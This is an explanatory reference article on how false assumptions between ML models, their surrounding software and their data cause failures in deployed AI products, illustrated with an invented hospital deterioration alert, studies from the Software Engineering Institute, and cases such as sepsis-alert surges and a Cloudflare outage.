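# Mismatch between models, surrounding systems and data in deployed AI

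## What a mismatch between model, system and data is

A mismatch in a deployed AI product is a false assumption about one part of the product that leads to harm. The assumption may be built into another part or held by the makers. For example, a medical risk model may have been trained on blood results in one unit of measurement and then receive them in another. A company may replace the language model behind its chatbot but keep instructions that only the old model followed reliably. In both cases, every part works as its makers intended, but the product fails. "AI alignment" usually refers to a different problem, that of models with harmful goals.

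### Model, system and data

A model is a function that a computer has learned from examples. It takes an input, such as a patient's age and blood results, and returns an output, such as the probability of a heart attack. A language model does the same with text, on a far larger scale. A model is useful only when somebody supplies the inputs, runs it and acts on the output.

It is not obvious where a model ends and the system around it begins. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and searched more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions. Most official definitions derive from a few texts by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and successive revisions of those texts made the boundary less clear. For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of trained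 parameters and an architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The EU's AI Act, in a passage reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, draws a similar boundary, under which a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds components such as a user interface.

Both texts count the model as part of the system. Here, "system" means everything around the model that puts it to use, because anyone looking for a fault needs to distinguish the two. It includes the data pipeline (the software that collects and transforms data before it reaches the model), the serving infrastructure (the code and hardware that run the model and return its output), any prompts and tools, the interface, and the people who act on the result.

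The distinction can also affect legal responsibility. In China's AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material. It faulted them rather than the underlying model because components they had added around the model led it to produce the material.

Training data are the examples from which the model learned, and production data are the inputs it receives in real use. A label is the true outcome or correct answer for one input, which people often learn only later. A model's parameters do not record which hospitals supplied the training data, which units they used or what a blank field meant. People have to remember these details or write them down, and many mismatches begin when they do neither.

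### Five layers of a production system

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) divides a working product into five layers. An invented example, which later sections reuse, illustrates them. Every morning, a hospital alert scores 1,000 inpatients for their risk of deteriorating within a day, and it pages a nurse whenever a score passes a set threshold.

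The preprocessing layer turns raw records into the model's inputs. In the hospital, it fetches heart rates and laboratory results, joins them to the right patient, converts units and fills in missing values. Engineers may have written this code twice, once for training and once for live use. If the two versions compute an input differently, which is called training-serving skew, even a sound model receives wrong inputs.

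The inference layer covers the steps from the prepared input to the output, including the choice of which model version to run. In some language-model products, it also includes a search step, where the software retrieves documents and the model writes an answer from them. A bad answer may then come from bad retrieval or bad writing, and Naveed and colleagues note that nobody can tell which without measuring the two separately.

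Only products in which a generative model acts in several steps have an agentic layer. This layer covers planning, memory, and choosing and using tools. It includes much of the harness, which is engineers' term for the prompts, tools, memory handling and default settings that turn a language model into a product or agent. The hospital alert has no agentic layer, but it would have one if the hospital added an agent to read the patient's chart and draft a note for the nurse. An agent's final answer can look correct even if the agent got stuck in loops, called tools with invalid arguments or took an unsafe action along the way.

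The serving infrastructure underneath consists of computers, networks, storage and platform services. The application and business layer is where people use the output. In the hospital, that means the pager, the nurse, the protocol for responding to an alert, and the number of nurses on the shift.

Distinguishing the layers is useful because a symptom in one often has its cause in another. A nurse who notices too many pages is seeing a symptom in the application layer. The cause could be a changed laboratory code in preprocessing, the wrong model version in inference, or a ward full of sicker patients, in which case every layer of software is working properly.

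### From architectural mismatch to ML mismatch

Software engineers had a name for this kind of failure, architectural mismatch, long before machine learning (ML) products were common. In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) described how their group at Carnegie Mellon University built Aesop, a generator of design tools for software architects, from four existing pieces: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a mechanism for broadcasting events between tools, and a mechanism for calling procedures in another program. All four were written in C or C++ and had already been used in several projects, and the group had the source code. The group expected to put them together in six months, with one person-year of work.

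The system took two years and nearly five person-years to build. The first prototype was huge and slow, and saving a diagram of some twenty objects at first took several minutes. Garlan and colleagues traced virtually all their trouble to conflicting assumptions among the parts, rather than to the parts themselves or their makers. One of the most serious conflicts was over which part held the main thread of control, and so determined what the program did next. The group had to rework one package's event loop substantially before it could run alongside another's event mechanism. Almost none of these assumptions were written down, so the group found them only by building the system.

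Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom returned to the subject in a second *Architectural Mismatch* (2009). They wrote that common standards, open-source software and shared platforms had removed some mismatches, but that the problem had also spread. In 1995 they had treated mismatch as something that happens before launch. By 2009, engineers were changing systems while they ran, so parts that had fit together could stop fitting while in use. The 2009 article sorts the remedies into preventing, detecting and repairing mismatch.

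Lewis, Bellomo and Galyardt (2019), at the Software Engineering Institute of the same university, described the machine-learning form of the problem in *Component Mismatches Are a Critical Bottleneck to Fielding AI-Enabled Systems*. Data scientists train the model, software engineers integrate it into a larger program, and operations staff deploy and monitor the whole. These three groups often work separately and use different words for similar things. The parts they look after also change independently and at different rates, so parts that fit together at launch may no longer fit a year later.

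In *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, which draws on interviews with practitioners, Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021) define an "ML mismatch" as a problem in developing, deploying or operating such a system that stems from incorrect assumptions by different stakeholders about its elements and has a negative consequence. They counted a problem described in an interview as a mismatch only if someone had assumed something false about an element of the system and sharing the relevant information would have prevented the problem. In their example, a software engineer assumes that a model can process live data as they are, but the data scientists had cleaned the data first. The problem would not have occurred if the data scientists had handed over the cleaning code with the model.

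A learned model differs from Aesop in an important way because it also depends on the statistical make-up of its training data, which an engineer can't discover by reading its parameters line by line. A program's requirements for its surroundings are at least somewhere in its code, where a patient engineer can find them.

### What the test leaves out

Under the second condition, Lewis and colleagues exclude problems that sharing information could not have solved, such as a data science team having too little data to train the model properly. They also exclude faults internal to one group's work, such as badly chosen model settings, engineers using different versions of Python, or a monitoring tool with no good way to alert its users. These exclusions were sensible for their purpose, since they wanted to know what the groups should tell each other.

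A hospital can suffer from a false assumption that nobody was in a position to correct. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of inpatients fell by 35%, yet total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363. The University of Michigan, one of the health systems, paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

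Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unknown whether it had fallen. Some of the additional alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average. There could still be a mismatch, because many hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, and COVID-19 is viral. Their response also depended on an assumption about how many alerts a ward can handle. The model's makers could not have warned hospitals about any of this in 2019.

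This reference therefore keeps the first condition and drops the second, so it also covers changes that nobody could have known about beforehand. Sparse training data on their own only make a model weak. They become part of a mismatch when a hospital relies on the model for a kind of patient with only a handful of examples in those data.

### When the data change

Statisticians describe changes of this kind with two symbols. X stands for the inputs and Y for the correct answer, so in the hospital X is everything the model receives about a patient and Y is whether that patient deteriorates. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination, and there are two ways to factor it:

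P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of an answer for a given input, and P(X|Y) is the probability of an input for a given answer. Distribution shift, or drift, is any change in this joint distribution between training and use, or over time in use. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that estimates what students know, distinguishes three types by the factor that changes:

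- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. The hospital opens a geriatric ward, so its patients are older, but a patient with given readings runs the same risk as before.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. More patients deteriorate in winter, but those who do have the same readings as deteriorating patients had in summer.
- Concept drift: P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. A new treatment arrives, and patients with the same readings now do better.

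Concept drift is perhaps the hardest of these to cope with, because P(Y|X) is exactly what a predictive model tries to estimate.

The types are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August on chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Since the detector has not changed, the X-rays must have, and the detector may no longer be accurate. It learned when pneumonia was rare, so it is likely to lean towards "no" in doubtful cases, and the true rate may well be above 5%.

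Suppose that 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do, in both summer and winter. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with a probability of about 0.9%. When 5% do, the probability is about 32%. This is label shift because the disease looks the same, yet a coughing patient is now 36 times as likely to have it. Label shift therefore also changes P(Y|X), and it changes P(X) because more people are coughing. An engineer who notices only that the inputs have changed cannot tell which type of shift has occurred. As Lipton and colleagues point out, correcting a model without labels for the new data requires assuming that something has stayed fixed.

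Writers on clinical AI do not always distinguish the types either. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives COVID-19 as a real example of concept drift, because hospital admissions shifted sharply towards higher-risk patients. By the strict definitions, that shift is a change in P(X), and concept drift occurs only if patients with the same recorded values now have different outcomes. Both probably happened at once during the pandemic.

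A change that looks dangerous also doesn't always matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* looked for shifts in the records of several hospitals. Two of them had switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which detects heart muscle damage, and this produced no detectable shift. At another hospital, shifts appeared in 2015 and 2018, when the number of two other blood tests changed. Unlike a new laboratory method, a gradual change in how often doctors order a test usually isn't announced.

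### Measuring how accurate the alert is

Of the 1,000 patients whom the invented alert scores each day, 5% deteriorate, which makes 50. Its results on an ordinary day look like this:

| | Deteriorates | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the alert goes off, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the other patients for whom it does not go off, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. A nurse experiences only this last figure. About seven in ten alerts are false alarms, even though the sensitivity and specificity seem respectable, because the patients who stay well outnumber the others nineteen to one.

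Positive predictive value therefore depends on the hospital as well as the model. If the alert is used at a hospital where only 2% of patients deteriorate, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it produces 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, a positive predictive value of 14%. At a hospital where 10% deteriorate, the value is 47%.

All these numbers also depend on the threshold, unlike the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 means the model cannot tell the two groups apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Statisticians call this ability discrimination. Calibration is a separate property, the match between predicted risks and actual rates. For example, one in ten of the patients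 assigned a 10% risk should deteriorate.

A model can rank patients correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and reached an AUC of 0.91 in one validation study. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, because the patients would stay in the same order. But every woman would appear to be at negligible risk, and a surgeon who relied on the estimates would operate too cautiously on the cancers. This is one reason why no AUC, however high, is enough by itself to show that a model is useful.

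Usefulness depends on how harmful each of the two kinds of error is, and the choice of threshold reflects a judgement about this. A common threshold for ADNEX is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient needs. Van Calster and colleagues mention clinicians from different countries who arrived at a range of 5% to 40%. In this section's terms, the threshold is part of the system, not the model. Two hospitals with the same model and the same patients may have good reasons to set it differently, and a hospital that copies another's threshold also adopts its judgement of how harmful each kind of error is.

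*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) explains that discrimination and calibration also respond differently when the mix of patients changes. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who deteriorate and specificity only from those who do not, so both depend on P(X|Y). Under pure label shift, sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same, but the model becomes miscalibrated. Calibration depends on P(Y|X), so a well-calibrated model remains so under covariate shift, but its AUC may rise or fall. The first pattern is typical of diagnosis, where the disease causes the readings, and the second is typical of prognosis, where present characteristics lead to a later outcome.

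Limited evidence from practice supports this. In published data on cardiovascular models, van Amsterdam found that AUC varied more between studies for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, but only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic. A deterioration alert also mixes inputs that precede the illness, such as age, with effects of the illness, such as a racing heart, so neither measure is sure to stay stable.

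### Why such failures are silent

Naveed and colleagues point out that an ML product's predictions can get worse while its response times, availability and error rates look normal. Engineers watch these measures because most software fails in a way that somebody notices. For example, a program that cannot reach its database stops, writes an error to a log and sets off an alarm.

The reason is that a model computes an output from any input in the right format. A model that takes a body temperature will accept 98.6 (Fahrenheit) or 37 (Celsius) and return a probability between 0 and 1 for either. The surrounding program checks that the output is a number in the right range, so both pass. Similarly, a language model returns well-formed text whether the search step fetched the right document or the wrong one. When the output is produced, no part of the product contains the correct answer to compare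 it with.

Labels arrive later and may be misleading. If the nurse responds to an alert and treats the patient in time to prevent deterioration, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm.

Some mismatches are obvious. Lewis and colleagues list models that run slowly because the production computers differ from those the data scientists had in mind, and models whose output is in a format the rest of the program cannot use. Engineers notice such problems on the first day. People also complain when a system sends too many alerts, as they did in Michigan, but not when it fails to send one.

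In the invented hospital, a software update might stop one blood test from reaching the model. The pipeline fills the gap with a normal value and logs no error. Sensitivity drops from 80% to 50%, so the number of patients who deteriorate without a warning rises from 10 to 25 a day. If specificity stays at 90%, the nurses receive 120 alerts a day instead of 135. Chance alone moves the daily total by about ten in either direction, so a day with 120 alerts would not seem unusual to them.

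## Recording what each part of the system assumes

In the invented hospital example, one blood test stopped reaching the alert, the pipeline filled in a normal value, and the nurses noticed nothing. An engineer had written the rule that did this, and the data scientists knew roughly how many patients lack a result on an ordinary day, but nobody had considered these facts together. The earliest chance to do so is before anyone connects the model to the rest of the product, so the first task in preventing mismatches is to write such assumptions down.

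### What people failed to tell each other

The most detailed evidence on which assumptions go unrecorded comes from the Software Engineering Institute study that defined ML mismatch. Between November 2019 and July 2020, Lewis and colleagues held one-hour interviews with 20 practitioners who had developed or deployed systems in real use. They asked for examples of mismatches, their consequences, and the information that would have prevented them. Two researchers independently judged whether each transcript passage described a mismatch, and a third helped settle disagreements. The team identified 140 mismatches and traced these to 232 pieces of information that nobody had passed on, since one mismatch could have several causes.

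| Subject of the missing information | Share of the 232 | Most frequent gaps, as a share of the row |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 36% | Test cases and data (17%); specifications and interfaces (17%) |
| Operational environment (where the model runs in use) | 16% | Runtime measurements, logs and user feedback (54%); available computing resources (32%) |
| Task and purpose | 15% | Business goals (29%); criteria for success (26%) |
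| Raw data | 10% | Time, place and method of collection (48%); meaning of fields and blanks (31%) |
| Development environment | 9% | Programming languages and tools (45%); specifications of neighbouring components (40%) |
| Operational (production) data | 8% | Statistics (37%); details of the data pipeline (21%); sources (21%) |
| Training data | 6% | Preparation steps (62%); statistics (23%) |

The trained model comes first, as expected, since it is the main thing that data scientists hand over to software engineers. *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models* (Lewis, 2024) lists reasons why test cases are missing. The people who build a model often have no requirements to test it against and no representative data. The engineers who receive it don't know how to test a learned model and have no documentation to start from.

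Even when data scientists supplied test data, it was often unsuitable. The engineers interviewed needed acceptable ranges for the output, because a retrained model rarely returns exactly the same number as before. They also needed faulty inputs to see how the model handles them, but data scientists rarely keep any.

The largest single gap was information from live use, with 20 of the 232 pieces. One data scientist described being asked to investigate a bad prediction but being unable to reproduce it without the original input. Task and purpose accounted for another 34. In one interview, a data scientist called this the most broken part of the process, because the assignment is often just a pile of data and a request to "go do some data science to it".

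### Who considers what important

Lewis and colleagues then surveyed the interviewees and, through them, their coworkers. They received 31 responses, 15 of them from people they had already interviewed. Respondents rated how important it is to share each kind of information.

All 16 data scientists rated the model's evaluation results as important or very important, but two of the ten software engineers did not. All ten engineers gave those ratings to test cases and to the rate at which production data arrive, but only 11 data scientists did so for the data rate. The other five respondents, who worked in operations or management, all rated the model's system configuration, such as the processors and libraries it needs, as important, as did 12 data scientists and seven engineers. With such differences in priorities, a team could build a model that the production computers cannot run.

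The ratings are a poor guide to which mismatches occurred. All 31 respondents rated the format and meaning of production data as important, but interviewees described only three mismatches of that kind. Runtime measurements were the most frequent gap in the interviews, yet they received more "not important" answers than anything else about the operational environment. Lewis and colleagues attribute this to how few operations staff answered the survey. Many interviewees could not name an operations person on their team when asked.

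Respondents rated almost everything as important, so small differences between professions mean little. Only five respondents were operations and management staff, so each accounts for 20 percentage points in that group's results. The interviewees were all contacts of the institute, and most were data scientists. More fundamentally, the study covers only problems that shared information would have prevented, so it can indicate which information tends to go missing but not what share of all failures better records would prevent.

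### Why nobody wrote it down

In *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022) studied how teams work together, using a broader group of 45 participants from 28 organisations. They found much the same gaps, though the two studies are not fully independent because Lewis worked on both. Product teams rarely gave model teams any requirements beyond accuracy and data security. Data documentation was almost never good enough for a model team to understand the data. One participant reported that two teams had held different assumptions about the model's inputs and discovered this only late in the project, after much back and forth.

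Part of the problem is vocabulary. A data scientist who mentions a model's "performance" usually means its accuracy, while a software engineer thinks of response time. Two teams can therefore agree that performance is good enough and mean different things.

A model team's lack of bargaining power is harder to fix. Teams that relied on another department for data almost never obtained an agreement to receive it continuously in a set format, quality or quantity. Their colleagues in that department had other priorities, and some openly doubted the project's value to the business. A form with a field for "expected format" is of limited use if nobody will commit to an answer. Nahar and colleagues recommend formal contracts about data where teams are distant from each other, along with automated checks. In a hospital, for example, the laboratory would have to agree to announce a change of units,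 and somebody would need the authority to enforce the agreement.

### Eight descriptors and a tool to compare them

The Software Engineering Institute turned its findings into descriptors, structured files that each record the properties of one part of a product. *What is Really Different in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems?* (Ozkaya, 2021) presents seven descriptors written in JSON Schema, a format that specifies which fields a data file should contain and their types. By then, the institute had replaced "operational" with "production" in two of the names after feedback from the survey. The current version, documented in CMU SEI's *TEC*, adds an eighth descriptor for the data pipeline.

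To see how they work together, take one input of the hospital alert, creatinine, a substance in the blood that indicates how well the kidneys work. American laboratories usually report it in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and many others use micromoles per litre (µmol/L). The invented entries might be:

- System context: the alert is for patients on general wards, excluding those on dialysis, whose creatinine is always high.
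- Raw data: two hospitals supplied the results, in mg/dL.
- Data pipeline: the code multiplies each result by 88.4 to get µmol/L, and replaces a blank with the median.
- Training data: the median is 80 µmol/L, and 15% of patients had no result.
- Trained model: it expects µmol/L.
- Development environment: the engineers' test records contain no blanks.
- Production environment: the server has 16 gigabytes of memory for scoring.
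- Production data: the laboratory sends results in µmol/L.

Each entry is reasonable by itself, but comparing them shows that the pipeline will convert a result that needs no conversion, turning a normal 80 into 7,072. It also shows that nobody has tested how the software handles a blank.

TEC is the institute's open-source tool for entering descriptors, sharing them and detecting such conflicts. To detect conflicts, Lewis and colleagues planned to write each known mismatch as a rule about particular fields. Some rules require two fields to be equal, such as the unit the pipeline expects and the unit the laboratory sends. Others compare quantities, such as the total memory the model and pipeline need and the memory the server has.

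A third kind applies a statistical test to two distributions. Suppose the training-data descriptor gives 30% of patients as aged 75 or over, and this morning 360 of the 1,000 patients are. The chi-square test takes the gap between the observed and expected number in each group, squares it, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results:

(360 − 300)² / 300 + (640 − 700)² / 700 ≈ 17.1

The program would report a difference for a value above 3.84, because such a value would occur on only about one day in twenty if the true share were still 30%. A person has to decide whether the difference matters.

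### A record for the hospital alert

A small team may not keep eight files up to date. It can instead list the assumptions most likely to cause trouble on a single page, and it helps to separate those a program can check from those it can't. All the figures below are invented.

| Field | Entry | A program can check | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and units | Age (years), heart rate (beats per minute), temperature (°C), creatinine (µmol/L) | Whether each input arrives, in the stated unit and a plausible range | Whether a new laboratory method gives comparable results |
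| Missing values | No creatinine for about 15% of patients | The share of blanks | Why doctors did not order the test |
| Time window | Latest reading from the 24 hours before 6 a.m. | The timestamps | Whether a timestamp marks the measurement or its entry into the record |
| Intended patients | Adults on general wards, not on dialysis | Age, ward and treatment codes | Whether patients on a new ward resemble those in the training data |
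| Response time | All scores by 6.15 a.m.; a nurse at the bedside within 30 minutes of a page | When scores and pages went out | Whether the nurses can keep this up |
| Expected alerts | 135 a day per 1,000 patients; investigate below 105 or above 165 | The daily count | Whether an unusual count means a fault or sicker patients |

This record would have exposed the failure with the missing blood test on the first morning, because the share of blanks would have jumped from 15% to 100%. The number of alerts would not have exposed it, since the fall from 135 to 120 a day was well inside the permitted range. The check for blanks has to run before the pipeline fills them in, because afterwards every patient appears to have a result.

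Most rows need both columns. A program can confirm that a patient is 80 years old and on ward 12, but someone who knows both the ward and the training data has to decide whether the alert is suitable there.

### Model cards, datasheets and negotiated tests

Two better-known kinds of record are the model card, a short report on a model's intended uses and measured performance, and the datasheet, which describes how a dataset was created and what it contains. In 2021, Lewis and colleagues objected that these and similar formats did not cover what software engineers and operations staff need, were not machine-readable, and served people choosing a model or dataset rather than people building a whole system.

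The second objection is now somewhat weaker, because the *reporting standard* from the Dutch interior ministry (MinBZK) uses a machine-readable format and has a system card separate from the model card. The first and third still apply when a hospital buys a model with an excellent card, because the people who wrote the card can't know the hospital's units, staffing or wards.

MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, pronounced "melt") begins earlier. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Dotterrer and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which the model's developers and its future users first negotiate a measure of accuracy and a level to reach. Once the developers have brought the model to that level, both sides negotiate requirements that come from the surrounding system, such as speed, cost and robustness. The developers write a test for each requirement, with a condition for passing, and the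 software collects the results in a report. MLTE now incorporates TEC, according to Webull's repost of the institute's press release, *New SEI Tool Enhances Machine Learning Model Test and Evaluation*.

The agreements go on MLTE's Negotiation Card template, which has fields for the risks of false positives and false negatives, the source and labelling of the data, and the expected, missing and special values of each data field. Each requirement covers what arrives, from where and under what circumstances, what should happen, and how to measure it. For the hospital, one might read: "The model receives 1,000 patient records from the pipeline during normal operations. It returns all scores within 15 minutes." An engineer can turn that into a test because it gives the number of records and the time limit.

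The template has no separate field for units, so a team has to remember to put them in the description. In the MLTE code, special values are optional free text. A program can read and display this text, but it cannot check production data against it until someone writes the check.

The second negotiation matters because many properties of a model depend on requirements that its developers can't see. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) sorted the quality attributes in existing standards and papers into 80 groups. They judged that developers could test 44 of these on the model and its pipeline alone, but for 40 of the 44, some requirements also come from the surrounding system. For example, a data scientist can measure how long the alert takes to score a patient, but has to learn from the hospital when the morning shift needs the list.

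### What a language-model product has to add

In the survey for the same paper, Lewis and colleagues asked practitioners which properties they test, and respondents considered 70% of those they named relevant to both language models and other models. Much of the record therefore carries over. But the MLTE template has no fields for several things that determine what a language-model product does. If the hospital added an agent that reads patients' charts and drafts notes, its record would need at least four more entries:

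- Model version: the exact version, because a provider may direct a general product name to a newer model.
- Prompt: the complete text of the instructions, including any that users never see.
- Tool definitions: the name, arguments and description of each tool, and whether the agent can change a patient's chart or only read it.
- Retrieval source: which documents the software searches, how recent they are, and which patients' charts it may open.

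A program can easily compare the prompt and tool definitions in use with those the team tested, and stop the agent from starting if they differ, but it can't detect from the text that an instruction works only because of behavior specific to the old model. A person who knows why an instruction is there should write the reason next to it, so that whoever replaces the model can test whether the reason still holds.

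Other entries may have to stay empty. A hospital that rents a language model usually doesn't know what is in its training data. As one practitioner in the same survey pointed out, this also makes it impossible to guarantee that the data didn't include the test questions. Products that combine several models need a further entry on how the models behave together. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, says in its documentation *3.4.2.3 Evaluation* that testing each part thoroughly is not enough, because the errors of different models can interact and connecting the models changes the response time.

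### Whether such records reduce failures

None of these publications tests whether projects that keep such records have fewer failures than projects that don't. In 2021 Lewis and colleagues listed validating the descriptors in industry as a next step. Maffey and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had not yet finished evaluating MLTE empirically. Lewis reported in 2024 that the US Army's AI centre, which helped to develop MLTE, used it with "very positive feedback and results", but gave no figures.

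The 2026 paper comes closest. All 22 practitioners surveyed agreed, 15 of them strongly, that considering quality attributes in testing reveals problems early that would otherwise surface only in production. Their answers are opinions about a general principle, and more than half of them had no experience with quality attributes beyond reading about them. A study of people using the quality model within MLTE was still only planned.

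The case for records therefore rests mainly on the 140 mismatches, and that evidence is weakened by hindsight. After a failure, an interviewee can say exactly which fact would have prevented it. Before the failure, that fact is one of hundreds that someone might write down, and the person who knows it may think it too obvious to record. Still, a one-page record takes little effort, so it seems reasonable to keep one without waiting for a trial.

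### Keeping the record true

The usual objection to documentation, that it goes out of date, is a strong one here. Participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues described data sources whose format, statistics or meaning changed without warning. One participant worked with tables of up to 10,000 columns, and other teams kept adding more. No one can keep a description of 10,000 columns accurate by hand, and a wrong record may be worse than none if engineers trust it.

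Programs can run the checks. From the start, Lewis and colleagues intended the descriptors for both people and automated detectors, which would use them during design and while the system runs. A program that compares the laboratory's units with the record every morning would detect a change within a day. Few of the 28 organisations that Nahar and colleagues interviewed were equipped for this, since only 11 collected any data from their products in use.

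Automatic checks do not keep the record up to date. A failed check shows that the data and the record disagree, but not which is wrong. When the hospital opens its geriatric ward, the age check will fail every morning until someone deals with it. The quickest way to stop the failures is to change the expected share of older patients, which corrects the record but leaves open whether the alert works for the new patients. No check will fail when an entry that needs human judgement goes out of date, so each of these entries needs a named owner who rereads it whenever the hospital changes its wards, its laboratory or the model.

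## Checking that production data reach the model as they did in training

Even when a written record correctly states what the laboratory sends and what the model expects, the model can receive something else. The data pipeline computes the model's inputs every morning from sources that other people control, and its code may differ from the code that prepared the training data. This can cause training-serving skew, a mismatch between the inputs in training and in production. Engineers can check for it by computing the same input for the same patient with both the training code and the production code.

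### How the inputs come to differ

In a guide based on experience at the digital bank Nubank, Almeida attributes skew mainly to miscommunication between data scientists, who train the model on stored tables, and engineers, who compute its inputs (features) from live systems. In one example, a feature is meant to count a customer's transfers in the last 24 hours, but an engineer takes "last day" to mean since midnight. In the invented hospital, which scores its patients at 6 a.m., the same misunderstanding would leave the alert with six hours of readings instead of 24.

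Missing and late values cause similar problems. Almeida describes training code that recorded the size of an empty list as a blank, while the live code recorded it as zero. Teams studied in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) traced wrong predictions to tables that had failed to update, so the model received old values. Other teams found filters that excluded too much data, or joins that combined tables under the wrong conditions.

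Inputs that matched the training data at launch can also stop matching later. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that an update to Stanford's record system changed medication names while the model was running. Inputs can differ even when their names and units stay the same. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (Li and Plebani, 2026) warns that a model trained on results from one measuring method may lose accuracy on results from another.

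The team that changes the data often doesn't know the model exists. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) lists six recurring classes of pipeline failure. In one of them, the owners of a table rename its columns, change their types or drop them, frequently without notice.

Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for many websites, published a detailed account of such a failure. One of its models scores every web request for signs that a bot sent it. A database query regenerates the list of the model's features every few minutes. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see more tables. The query did not specify which database to search, so it began to return duplicate rows. The list normally held about 60 features but now exceeded the 200 for which the software had reserved memory.

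Cloudflare was running two versions of the software that routes its traffic. The new one crashed, and websites across the network returned errors. The old one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers with rules against bots would have blocked many genuine visitors. The permissions change had worked as intended, but the query was written on the false assumption that it would return columns from only one database.

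In 2015, Google engineers named the general problem "hidden technical debt". Technical debt is the extra work that a shortcut in software creates later. In products with a learned model, much of it lies in data dependencies, where one program relies on data that another produces. Renaming a function usually causes an error in code that still uses the old name, but an engineer who changes a table may get no warning about the models that depend on it. Naveed and colleagues count data dependencies among the main operational risks of such products, in which the model is commonly only a small part.

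### Facts that nobody knew yet

Training data are historical, so they can contain facts that nobody knew when the model would have had to make its prediction. Data scientists call this leakage. Because these facts reveal part of the answer, the model does well in testing but worse in use, where they are missing.

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital from only the diagnosis codes of 422,534 admissions. Hospitals finalise these codes for billing after the patient has left. The best model reached an AUC of 0.976, higher than that of published models that used far more of the record. Its most influential codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

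They then reviewed 100 prediction studies based on the same database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an event during a hospital stay, 37 used diagnosis codes from that same stay, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. These were research models, so the count does not show how many hospitals use a model with this fault.

Timestamps cause less obvious leaks. Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at 5.50 a.m. and enters it at 7.15. If data scientists select training data by time of measurement, the model behind a 6 a.m. alert trains on a reading that would not have been available at 6 a.m. Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend selecting data by when the record system stored them. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values*, which estimates blood results in intensive care, used a stricter rule, withholding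 every such result from the current hour and the hour before because the laboratory might not have reported it yet.

Developers can also create a leak on purpose to learn what one looks like. An intensive-care model in *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs* reached an AUC above 0.98 when its developers let it use data from after the outcome. If a model scores that high on a hard clinical problem without a deliberate leak, its developers should check the timestamps in its data.

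### Testing each batch against a schema

The checking procedure has five steps:

1. Infer a schema from the training data. For each input, it gives the type, the permitted values or range, and the usual share of blanks.
2. Test each new batch against the schema, and check that the data are recent.
3. Log the features that the model actually received, with an identifier and the time.
4. Recompute those features with the training code.
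5. Match the two sets by identifier and compare them record by record.

Google developed much of the early software for the first two steps. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argued that errors in the input data can cancel out any gain from a better algorithm, and that engineers should treat data as equally important. In one example from Google, a text feature arrived in lower case in production but had capitals inside the words in the training data, because separate code had produced the two. The model measurably improved once the team converted the training data to lower case. Such examples show that the checks find real faults, but do not show how many faults the checks miss.

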